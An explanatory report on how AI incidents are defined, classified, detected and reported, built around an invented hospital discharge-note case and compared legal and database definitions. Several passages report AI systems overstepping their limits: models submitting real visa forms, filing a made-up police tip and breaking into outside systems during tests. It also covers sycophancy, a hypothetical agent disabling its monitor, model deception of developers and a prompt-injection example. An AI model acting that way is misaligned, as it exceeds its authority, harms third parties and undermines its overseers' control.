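# AI incidents after deployment: how they are defined, classified, detected, reported and explained

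## The steps from an AI failure to a lesson learned

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice. Some definitions also include near misses, events that could readily have caused harm but did not. Recording and explaining an incident gives people who run similar systems a chance to prevent another like it. Learning from incidents takes seven steps. People have to agree on what counts as an incident (definition), sort incidents into kinds (classification), notice them (detection) and pass the facts to someone who can use them (reporting). Investigators then look for the causes of a particular incident (causal analysis) and ask whether incidents of its kind are becoming more frequent (trend analysis). Finally, somebody changes the system or the way people use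 it (correction). Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, treat most of these steps as one pipeline. They found that current definitions, categories, monitoring practices and report forms vary so much that records from different places are hard to compare.

Incident reporting comes from older industries. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and a separate scheme has collected more than a million confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and flight attendants. Medicine took up incident reporting on a large scale later, especially after the US Institute of Medicine, in its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, urged hospitals to report serious errors. AI had nothing similar until researchers and volunteers began compiling public collections of incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which its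 founder, Sean McGregor, described in 2021. In *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 survey of the field, Turri and Dzombak counted three public databases and noted that disclosure was not mandatory. The EU's 2024 AI Act introduced a duty to report "serious incidents". California followed in 2025 with SB 53, a law on the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act has since adopted California's definition of a reportable event.

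### Why testing before release is not enough

Companies test AI systems before release with benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) and with red-teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such tests as valuable. But the tests mostly take place under controlled conditions, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs.

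The simplest difficulty is scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a failure has probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that occurs in 2 of every 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has an 18% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take about 15,000 uses. Jones and colleagues offer a way to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment, but it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same mix.

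Tests run before deployment often fail to predict how an AI system will behave in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) explains that the data change over time, users change their behaviour in response to the system, and people use it in ways its makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls this difference between test results and real-world behaviour an "evaluation gap". It cites an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm made errors, including unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, yet scored about the same on benchmarks. It also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. The report gives no rate for those answers, so the study is better evidence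 that the gap exists than of its size.

A test can also leave out the behavior that later goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fed their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and the company launched anyway. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday staff could see from early use that something was wrong, and on Monday they began to restore the old version.

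A system may also change after testing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how companies that sell access to language models change the model, its safety rules and the surrounding software while customers keep calling the same address. It cites one measurement in which the share of code written by GPT-4 that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version name. By June, a customer's test results from March no longer described the model in use. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) observes that nothing in an old audit result shows that it is out of date.

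These are the reasons for post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting data on a system in real use to notice failures and keep evidence about them. Participants in NIST's workshops described it as costly, hard to reconcile with privacy and poorly rewarded by the market. It also finds failures only after they have happened, possibly after they have harmed someone. It therefore can't replace testing, though its findings can improve later tests.

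### An invented case: the missing blood-thinner warning

In this invented case, a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft discharge notes, which a patient's family doctor reads to learn what happened in hospital and what to watch for. A software firm built the assistant on another company's language model. The patient records and finished notes stay inside the hospital.

Patients who go home on a blood thinner, a drug that prevents clots but makes any bleeding more dangerous, should have a warning in their notes. The assistant omits this warning from 2 of the first 10,000 notes. After the model company updates its model, the assistant omits it from 12 of the next 40,000. Nurses who check the notes against the medication chart catch 13 of the 14 omissions. They miss one from after the update, and that patient bleeds.

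This arrangement closely resembles a real one. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested such a tool at a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. Epic, which supplies the hospital's records software, made the tool and chose to run it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers could not replace the model, and Epic kept the exact wording of its instructions secret. Eight clinicians compared 292 machine-written summaries with doctors' summaries for the same patients, without knowing which was which. Overall scores did not differ, but the machine's summaries scored lower for completeness (a median of 4.5 out of 5, against 5), and both reviewers trusted 85.3% of them, against 95.5% of the doctors'. In routine use, the hospital requires clinicians to review and edit every draft.

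Omission is also a likely failure for such a tool. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gathered 147 comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patient charts. Where the physicians found inaccuracies, they mentioned missing information more often than invented information. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the lower completeness scores in Groningen. A trial of Groningen's size would probably not have exposed the hypothetical fault, because at a rate of 2 omissions in 10,000 notes, there is about a 94% chance that 292 notes contain none.

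### Who holds which evidence

Seven parties are involved in the case. Three are easy to confuse. The developer builds a model, the provider puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer uses that system in its own work.

| Party | In the invented case | Evidence it holds | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company behind the language model | Training data, internal test results, the date and content of each update | What customers have built, and what happened to patients |
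| Provider | The software firm | Its instructions to the model, product settings, complaints from all its hospitals | Changes behind the model's name; patient records |
| Deployer | The hospital | The notes, the medication charts, the number of notes, staff reports | The model's workings; the same fault in other hospitals |
| User | Nurses and doctors | The omission itself, and the correction they made | Whether colleagues keep meeting it |
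| Affected person | The patient | The injury, and what staff said at discharge | Often, that an AI system drafted the note |
| Authority | A regulator | Reports from many organisations, and sometimes a legal power to ask for more | Whatever nobody reports |
| Incident database | A public collection | Published accounts from many sectors and countries | Near misses that never leave the ward |

No single row of the table is enough to explain the bleed. Rao and colleagues found the same complaint throughout the literature and workshops they drew on: each company in the chain has only partial information, and a model developer does not learn how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports what it finds.

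Some of the limits on what companies can see are deliberate. In Groningen, no identifiable patient data went to Epic or OpenAI, and the hospital's arrangement ruled out human review of the tool's inputs and outputs by outside companies. Model developers also restrict their own staff. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced a period of poor answers to three infrastructure bugs. The company explained, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that its privacy controls limit when engineers may read users' conversations and that this had hampered the investigation. Patients and customers have good reason to want such rules, but the rules also keep evidence from the engineers best able to interpret it.

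*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers of medical products track drift and stability, while hospitals and other adopters check that clinical work remains safe. It notes that data silos may get in the way, as they do in the invented case. The software firm can measure response times and error messages, but neither will show an omitted warning, so it is left to the nurses to notice. Even where monitoring is good, people detect more incidents than one might expect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

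### How a gap at one step disables the next

If the hospital defines an incident as an event that injured someone, its log will contain one entry. The 13 omissions that the nurses caught will go unrecorded, so an investigator will have no pattern to look for. A definition that includes near misses would put all 14 in the log, but busy nurses would have to fill out 13 more forms about notes that hurt nobody.

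Even with all 14 reports on file, nurses may classify them differently. If some choose "medication error" and others "IT problem", a search under either heading will find only some of the reports, and the fault will look rarer than it is.

An organisation has to collect the data that allow it both to notice an incident and to understand its causes, which Sidhu and colleagues call incident monitoring. A nurse who types in the missing warning has protected the patient, but the faulty draft is lost unless the software kept a copy. The nurse then has to report the remaining evidence to the hospital, the hospital to the software firm, and the firm to the model company. If the report stops at the hospital, every other hospital with the same assistant goes on using it without being warned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a fault in one model can spread to all the applications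 that depend on it, so customers of quite different products may also go unwarned.

Suppose all of those steps go well, except that nobody recorded which version of the model produced each note. This is an easy mistake to make, because software firms can request a model by an alias, a general name that the model company points at whatever version it currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each alias currently stands for. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them is the one in the published safety evaluation. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept one alias the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

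Without version records, the hospital knows only that there were 14 omissions in 50,000 notes, or 2.8 per 10,000. The notes are dated, but the dates help only someone who knows when the model changed. With version records, an investigator can compare 2 omissions in 10,000 notes from the old version with 12 in 40,000 from the new one. Chance could easily produce that rise from 2 to 3 per 10,000, so it is only a lead. The firm can follow it up by running both versions repeatedly on the charts of patients who went home on blood thinners and counting the omissions. Without the records, nobody knows which two versions to compare, or that there is anything to compare. The monitoring guidelines that Sidhu and colleagues propose therefore ask organisations to log the model version with each input and output, and to keep a time-stamped history of updates and other changes.

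Even a company with access to its own history of changes can struggle to explain a failure. In the spring of 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes, made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. Each affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like one vague decline. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, and internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems. One of the changes contained a bug that had passed code reviews and automated tests, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm it as a cause. By 20 April the company had reversed or repaired all three changes. A customer who knew about the complaints but not the dates of the changes could hardly have separated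 their effects.

The missing record also makes trends harder to analyze. Omissions rose sixfold after the update, but the hospital wrote four times as many notes, so omissions per note rose 50%. An analyst needs the number of omissions and the number of notes for each version.

The correction then predictably misses the model change. With no sign of that change, the hospital's inquiry blames the nurse who missed the fourteenth omission, and the hospital orders more training in checking notes. The training may help, but the assistant stays the same, and the next update arrives with as little notice as the last. If the firm had kept a version record and confirmed the link between the update and the omissions, it could have gone back to the earlier model while it was still available, or added an automatic check of each note against the medication chart. It could also have included patients on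 blood thinners in the tests that a new model version must pass before the assistant uses it.

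## What counts as an AI incident

The hospital in the invented case could log one incident or fourteen, depending on whether it counts omissions that a nurse caught. There is no settled rule for AI incidents. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that agrees common policy standards, still described "AI incident" as an "emerging term". Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions in public databases, policy documents and laws, and found that they differ even on whether an incident must have a victim.

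These definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. Volunteers use a database's definition to decide which events to record, and a broad one has few drawbacks. A legal definition determines which companies have to report and may expose them to penalties, so legislators have reason to keep it narrow.

### Six definitions compared

The AI Incident Database has the broadest definition. It covers an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". Editors can therefore include an event without establishing that the harm happened or that the AI caused it, which suits people who work from news reports and can't investigate for themselves.

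The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm must be one of four kinds: injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment.

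AIAAIC, a public repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, includes events that only "potentially" cause harm. But the event must be sudden, become public, and take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

The EU's AI Act lists much the same harms as the OECD, but with higher thresholds. It defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the breach of these obligations has no severity threshold, and unlike the OECD's list, the Act's omits harm to communities. The Act doesn't define "incident".

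California's SB 53 covers only frontier models, the most capable ones. Its "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, the statute's term for a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage, turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
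- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The deception clause does not require any harm. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same list, but an earlier version would have required at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least a billion dollars of damage.

The newest definition comes from three US agencies: NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 16 October 2026 they published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, so the practices use the term "SI control incident". According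 to the National Law Review, this means that an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit rules, controls or security measures for limiting the agent's task or keeping humans in oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that fell short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

| Definition | Harm done or only possible | Kind and severity | The AI's causal role | Who or what suffers |
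|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Either; an allegation is enough | Any | "Implicated" | People, property, environment |
| OECD | Done | Four kinds, mostly with no minimum | Leads to harm, directly or indirectly | People, groups, infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment |
| AIAAIC | Either, if public | Disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Not in the wording | Not in the wording |
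| EU "serious incident" | Done | Four kinds, three with a high minimum | Leads to harm, directly or indirectly | People, infrastructure, rights, property, environment |
| California "critical safety incident" | Done, except for deception | Death, injury or catastrophe | Stolen, out of control, deceptive, or the source of a catastrophe | People, mainly; for deception, nobody yet |
| US "control incident" | No harm needed | A significant breach of controls | The agent acted without instruction | Possibly nobody |

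A near miss, such as an omitted warning that a nurse caught, differs from a hazard, which is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The model company's freedom to change its model without telling the hospital is a hazard even when every note is correct.

The federal guidance also uses "near miss" differently. The term usually means that someone nearly got hurt, but in the guidance a "control near-miss" means that an agent nearly broke its operator's controls. An agent can break those controls without putting anyone in danger, and a patient can nearly die while the AI stays within its task. A combined count of near misses from a hospital and an AI company would therefore have no clear meaning.

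### Four hard cases

If an AI assistant omits a blood-thinner warning and a nurse adds it, the omission counts as a "near harm" in the AI Incident Database. It doesn't meet the OECD or EU definitions because nobody was injured, or AIAAIC's because nobody outside the ward heard of it. It also isn't a control incident, because the assistant did its job badly but didn't go beyond it.

The omission that the nurses missed is easier to classify, but it may not have caused the bleed. Patients on blood thinners sometimes bleed even when their notes are complete. Under the OECD and EU definitions, someone has to judge that the omission led to the bleed, at least indirectly. The AI Incident Database requires only that the assistant was involved and that someone alleges harm. California's definition excludes the case because nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

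Definitions of an AI incident differ in how well they cover small harms spread across many people. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached users over a weekend in April 2025. Suppose a similar chatbot left a million people slightly worse off, but none of them ill enough to see a doctor. Each case would be too minor for the EU's health category, and the wording offers no obvious way to add the cases together. The OECD's definition covers such harm more easily because it sets no minimum for harm to health and includes harm to groups and communities. AIAAIC's definition uses the word "sudden", which hardly describes a slow decline.

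The EU's category for harm to legal rights has no severity threshold. If a hiring tool pushed women a few places down every shortlist, each applicant might lose very little, but the tool could still cause a serious incident if it broke the relevant obligations. The law can therefore cover a small unfairness more easily than a small injury, however many people suffer the injury.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose hidden text tells a hospital's email agent to forward patients' letters to a stranger, and the agent does so. The harm-based definitions can cover this if it breaches patients' rights. Under the federal guidance, the action counts as instructed because the order came from an "adversarial source", so the injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

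The agencies made the exclusion because a computer system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI is the source of the trouble in a control incident, and the two need different repairs. Hoefer (2026) defends this distinction in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, arguing that an attack and an agent's own departure from its task are different events even when they produce similar headlines. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's executive objects that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for the affected organisations.

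The exclusion makes sense for studying why agents exceed their instructions, but it works much less well as a test of whether to report. At first, the hospital sees only that letters went to a stranger. It learns whether someone planted an instruction only after investigating, if at all. NIST may eventually cover the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans for guidance on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a companion part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

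In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises one case, in which an unreleased research model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a government visa application. The practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model then went to the real website and submitted the real form. Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, in which a model works around an obstacle when it can't finish the task as given.

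Anthropic didn't name the agency. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the State Department's figures of 19 nonimmigrant visa applications in August and one in May. All were submitted through the department's public web form, and nobody had broken into its systems. Officials processed none of the applications because all were incomplete.

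Anthropic and the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, described the seriousness of the events very differently. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes Anthropic as writing that the cases it had found so far "had minimal real-world impact". The Force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic had an interest in making the events look small, and the Force was announcing a new demand that companies report incidents.

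The applications do not fit the harm-based definitions well. No traveller lost a visa, no officer handled a form, and it is hard to identify an injury that nearly happened. They fit the federal definition much better, because nobody told the model to file a real application and it went outside the practice copy to which its task was limited. Hoefer concludes that the case looks much like a control incident. Twenty incomplete forms may not seem "significant", but that word describes the action rather than its result. The guidance also gives unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example of a control incident, and an application to a government department is probably such a communication.

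In a nearly opposite case from the same Anthropic report, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to Philadelphia police. The site's spam filter blocked it. This was a much clearer near harm than the incomplete visa form, yet the model's instructions barred only logging in and sharing personal information, not submitting forms. Calling the tip a control incident therefore relies on an "implicit" rule against lying to the police. Few people would dispute that such a rule exists, but the case shows how much the classification can depend on what counts as "implicit".

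### Whether near misses should count

The argument for counting near misses has four premises:

1. The same fault can lead to a near miss or an injury, and what separates them is often something else, such as an alert nurse.
2. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they reveal a fault sooner.
3. A near miss also shows which safeguard worked.
4. People who know about the fault and the safeguard can act before the fault injures someone.

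At the hospital, an omission turned up about once in every 3,600 notes but an injury only once in 50,000, so tracking omissions can reveal a problem much sooner. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries formally collect near-miss reports to help detect trouble, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Hoefer adds that collections of these reports can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

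The weakest premise is that near misses and injuries share causes. Nurses may catch obvious omissions and miss subtle ones, in which case near-miss records would mostly describe faults that people already handle well. Investigators who relied on those records could fix the wrong thing. The remedy is to record injuries and near misses together, because comparing them over time shows which alarming events rarely lead to harm.

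A more practical objection is the number of events. If an AI service answered a billion queries a day and failed as often as the hospital's assistant did before the update, in 2 of every 10,000 uses, it would fail 200,000 times a day. Even if only a small share of those failures were near misses, nobody could investigate each one. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already burden the people who check them. But recording an event does not require anyone to investigate it. Software can count similar events, and people can examine a sample along with any that are unusually serious. The hospital cannot automate this as easily, because a nurse has to notice the omission first. The form nurses use should take seconds to fill in, or they will stop using it.

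The term is also vague. Almost any error could have caused harm if enough other things had gone wrong, so a hospital might end up logging even spelling mistakes. A workable test is whether the person reporting can name the likely victim, the likely injury and what prevented it. The omitted warning meets this test because the reporter can name the patient, the risk of a bleed and the nurse who checked the chart. The same omission in the notes of someone who doesn't take blood thinners would not count. Careful nurses will sometimes disagree about borderline cases, but probably not often enough to make the records useless.

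Companies also have a reason not to report near misses. Hoefer notes that a candid report may include what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company that has hurt nobody would take on this risk mostly for the benefit of others. The federal practices partly address this by making it voluntary to share control near misses with the government.

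The objections are much stronger against a legal duty to report every near miss than against a definition that includes near misses. Organisations can log near misses and databases can accept them, while the law requires reports only of grave harm and a few especially dangerous near misses. California's deception clause already works this way.

### Events before release

Definitions that cover only AI systems in ordinary use would leave out the visa applications, because the model was still under test. They would also leave out more serious events, such as the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*.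 The executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or testing that four companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half reached an outside party.

These cases show that models under test can reach outsiders. Whether the company had released the model makes no difference to the victim, so a definition concerned with harm should cover models under test. The OECD's already does, since it applies to the "development" of AI systems as well as their use. Models under test may even be more dangerous than released ones. The federal guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to a CISA statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

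The main argument against counting test findings as incidents is that tests are meant to make systems fail. If each finding counted, the most careful company, which tested hardest, would have the worst record, and it might then test less. Behaviour in tests can also be a poor guide to behaviour in use. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, Anthropic had told the models in the hacking tests that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left them connected.

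California's deception clause deals with the first problem by leaving out behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. That seems the right place to draw the line. A model that deceives testers who are checking for deception has produced a test result. But an evaluation does not excuse a model that files a real form when its task was to fill in a practice one, because nobody was testing for that. In the hacking tests, the models' mistaken belief that they were offline helps explain the break-ins, but the three organisations were still broken into.

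Events that stay inside the company are harder to classify. Suppose an agent switches off its own monitor during training in a sealed environment, and engineers stop the run. Nobody outside the company is affected, so this is not an incident under the harm-based definitions, and one could argue that the sealed environment worked. The federal definition covers it, and Hoefer stresses that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. The reason to record it is that the company may rely on the same kind of monitor after release, when the agent is no longer in a sealed environment.

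The practical solution is to record such events but mark the stage at which they happened and whether they affected anyone outside. Readers interested only in harm to the public can then exclude contained events, and those studying control failures can include them. A single total would mix how many people AI systems harmed with how much testing companies did.

### One incident or many

People who agree on a definition can still count incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved how to count incidents when a failure recurs, or when one model's harm is spread over many people or deployments. After the update, the hospital's assistant omitted 12 warnings. Nurses caught 11, and one patient bled. The number of incidents here depends on whether the unit is the update, the omitted warning or the injured patient.

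| Unit | Incidents after the update | What moves the number, apart from the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1 | How carefully nurses check |
| Faulty note | 12 | How many notes the hospital writes |
| Hospital affected | 1 | How many hospitals buy the assistant |
| Underlying fault | Probably 1 | What investigators conclude about the cause |

If nine more hospitals used the same assistant with the same results, there would be 120 faulty notes at ten hospitals, all from one underlying fault. A database would show ten incidents if each hospital filed a report but only one if the software firm reported for all of them, which would make the assistant look ten times safer.

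Counting faults seems natural for engineers, because one repair would fix all the omissions, but it requires knowing the cause, which nobody does at first. The assistant had already omitted 2 warnings before the update. Perhaps the update made an old fault slightly worse, and all 14 omissions belong to one incident that began earlier. Perhaps the update added a new fault, and there are two incidents. Or perhaps the update changed nothing, and the higher rate is due to chance. The incident's starting date differs in each case, which matters when a legal deadline runs from the moment somebody discovers the incident.

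The visa case has the same difficulty. Counting by form gives 20 incidents, and counting by month gives two. Counting by cause may give one, since Mint reports that the model went to the real site several times in the same evaluation. A TechRadar article gives about 30 accounts from the companies but puts the real number at more than 80, based on its author's own rough tally, which also includes documented instances. Without a common unit, readers cannot tell how much of that difference comes from undisclosed events and how much from a different way of counting.

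The safest method is to record the smallest unit, here each faulty note, with its date and model version, and to link records that seem to share a cause. If investigators later decide that the 12 omissions had two causes, they can regroup the records. An organisation that recorded only "one incident: missing warnings" can't identify the 12 omissions from that entry.

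## Classifying incidents by harm and by cause

At the hospital, some nurses filed the missing blood-thinner warnings under "medication error" and others under "IT problem". Both labels were right, because the first describes what might have happened to the patient and the second describes where the fault lay. Anyone who designs a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for sorting incidents, has to decide which of these to record. A regulator choosing what to inspect first mostly needs to know what harm AI systems do, while an engineer trying to prevent a repeat needs to know why they fail. Sidhu and colleagues divide the existing taxonomies into those that classify by harm and those that classify by cause, although one of the main ones mixes the two.

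### Sorting by harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, developed its harm framework partly by annotating about 100 records from the AI Incident Database. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity, such as a person, company or place; a harm it suffered or could have suffered; an AI system; and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. A 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall, does not qualify because staff had not set the brakes after a maintenance check. The 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian qualifies because the car's software struggled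 to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians.

The framework sorts these harms in two ways. Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can verify it: an injury, a financial loss, or damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm, such as biased treatment or a breach of privacy, usually cannot be observed directly. The framework also separates harms that happened ("harm events") from harms that had a reasonable probability of happening ("harm issues"). For its work on the AI Incident Database, CSET added the near miss, in which only luck, randomness or an "atypical intervention" prevented a tangible harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a harm issue.

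That wording is a problem for the 13 omissions that the hospital's nurses caught. Checking notes against the medication chart is routine there, not atypical, so a strict annotator would file the omissions as issues. They would then look less serious because the check that caught them is reliable.

CSET's categories identify the kind of harm but not its severity or spread, which Hoffmann and Frase left for later work. Any injury counts, even scraped skin. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, added a severity scale with ten categories based on CSET's. He built it for MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to label the AI Incident Database's records. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page, the scale now has 13 categories, including three new ones for psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each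 category has five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic".

The levels are ranks, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Mylius does not claim that a 3 for financial loss equals a 3 for physical harm, so averaging across categories would produce a number with no clear meaning. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader can't distinguish a trivial injury from none. Because the scale rates one incident at a time, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

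### Sorting by cause

Causes are harder to label than harms because annotators rarely know them. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), designed for outsiders who have little more than news reports. Annotators fill in three linked lists covering the system's goal (such as face recognition), the methods used to build it (such as a particular kind of neural network), and the technical failure that led to the harm (such as training data that represent some groups badly).

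Annotators start with the AI system's goal, which is the easiest thing to identify from a news report. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal and combine these with technical knowledge to infer the likely method. They then do a second lookup that also takes the method into account, which helps them infer the failure cause. They link each label to the passages that support it and mark it "known" if they are nearly certain or "potential" if it is a likely guess. In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of labels were known and the rest were potential. The average incident had 1.20 goals but 3.78 failure causes, perhaps because annotators who cannot identify the cause list several candidates.

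Relying on earlier annotations makes good use of thin evidence, but it is partly circular. If annotators guessed that biased training data caused earlier face-recognition failures, the next annotator will find those guesses and may repeat them. The database would then seem to contain many independent cases of one cause. Readers can guard against this by filtering out "potential" labels, but that removes about half the data. Establishing what caused an incident takes an investigation with access to the system.

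GMF also covers only technical faults. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that many incidents involve none. In a deepfake incident, for example, the software works as intended and produces a realistic fake image or recording that harms the victim.

MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks drawn from published sources, has a shorter causal taxonomy that can handle misuse. Its three fields are entity (whether an AI, a human or something else was the main cause), intent (whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (before or after deployment). The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents. Intent is a useful way to sort them, with 560 unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 others. Timing is almost useless for this because 958 of the incidents (97%) are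 "post-deployment". The field was designed for risks, many of which arise while a system is being built, whereas most public incident records begin with harm in use.

### MIT's seven domains

The repository's second taxonomy has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains, though the AI Incident Database displays a version with 23. The incident counts below come from *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which used a copy of the tracker's data with 1,498 incidents.

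| Domain | Example of a subdomain | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unequal performance across groups | 243 |
| Privacy and security | Leaking or inferring sensitive information | 112 |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 196 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 567 |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | 42 |
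| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Decline in employment quality | 24 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Lack of capability or robustness | 314 |

Sidhu and colleagues group this taxonomy with the harm-based ones, but only some of its domains describe harms. "Discrimination" describes what happened to the victims, "malicious actors" describes who did it, and "system failures" describes why it happened. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal money, the incident goes under "malicious actors", and the label does not show that anyone lost money. Mylius added the severity scale because the domains have no category for death, financial loss or property damage.

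Some subdomains are also very broad. On the AI Incident Database's page, "lack of capability or robustness" contains 253 of the 261 incidents in the system-failure domain. The hospital's missing warning would probably go in the same subdomain as cars that failed to stop and cameras that followed the wrong object.

### One wrongful arrest under each system

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to the thief. NPR's *'The Computer Got It Wrong'* (2020) reports that the thief took five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Shinola shop. *Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart*, by the American Civil Liberties Union, which filed a complaint on his behalf, reports that officers arrested Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young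 daughters, and held him for nearly 30 hours.

The case is *Incident 74* in the AI Incident Database, and its page has entries for two editions of the CSET taxonomy and for the GMF and MIT taxonomies. In the first CSET edition, an annotator rated the software's autonomy "High", which the page defines as no human taking part in carrying out the action. But police officers made the arrest, so "low", for software that only informs a human decision, seems to fit better. The entry for the second edition contains only the incident's number.

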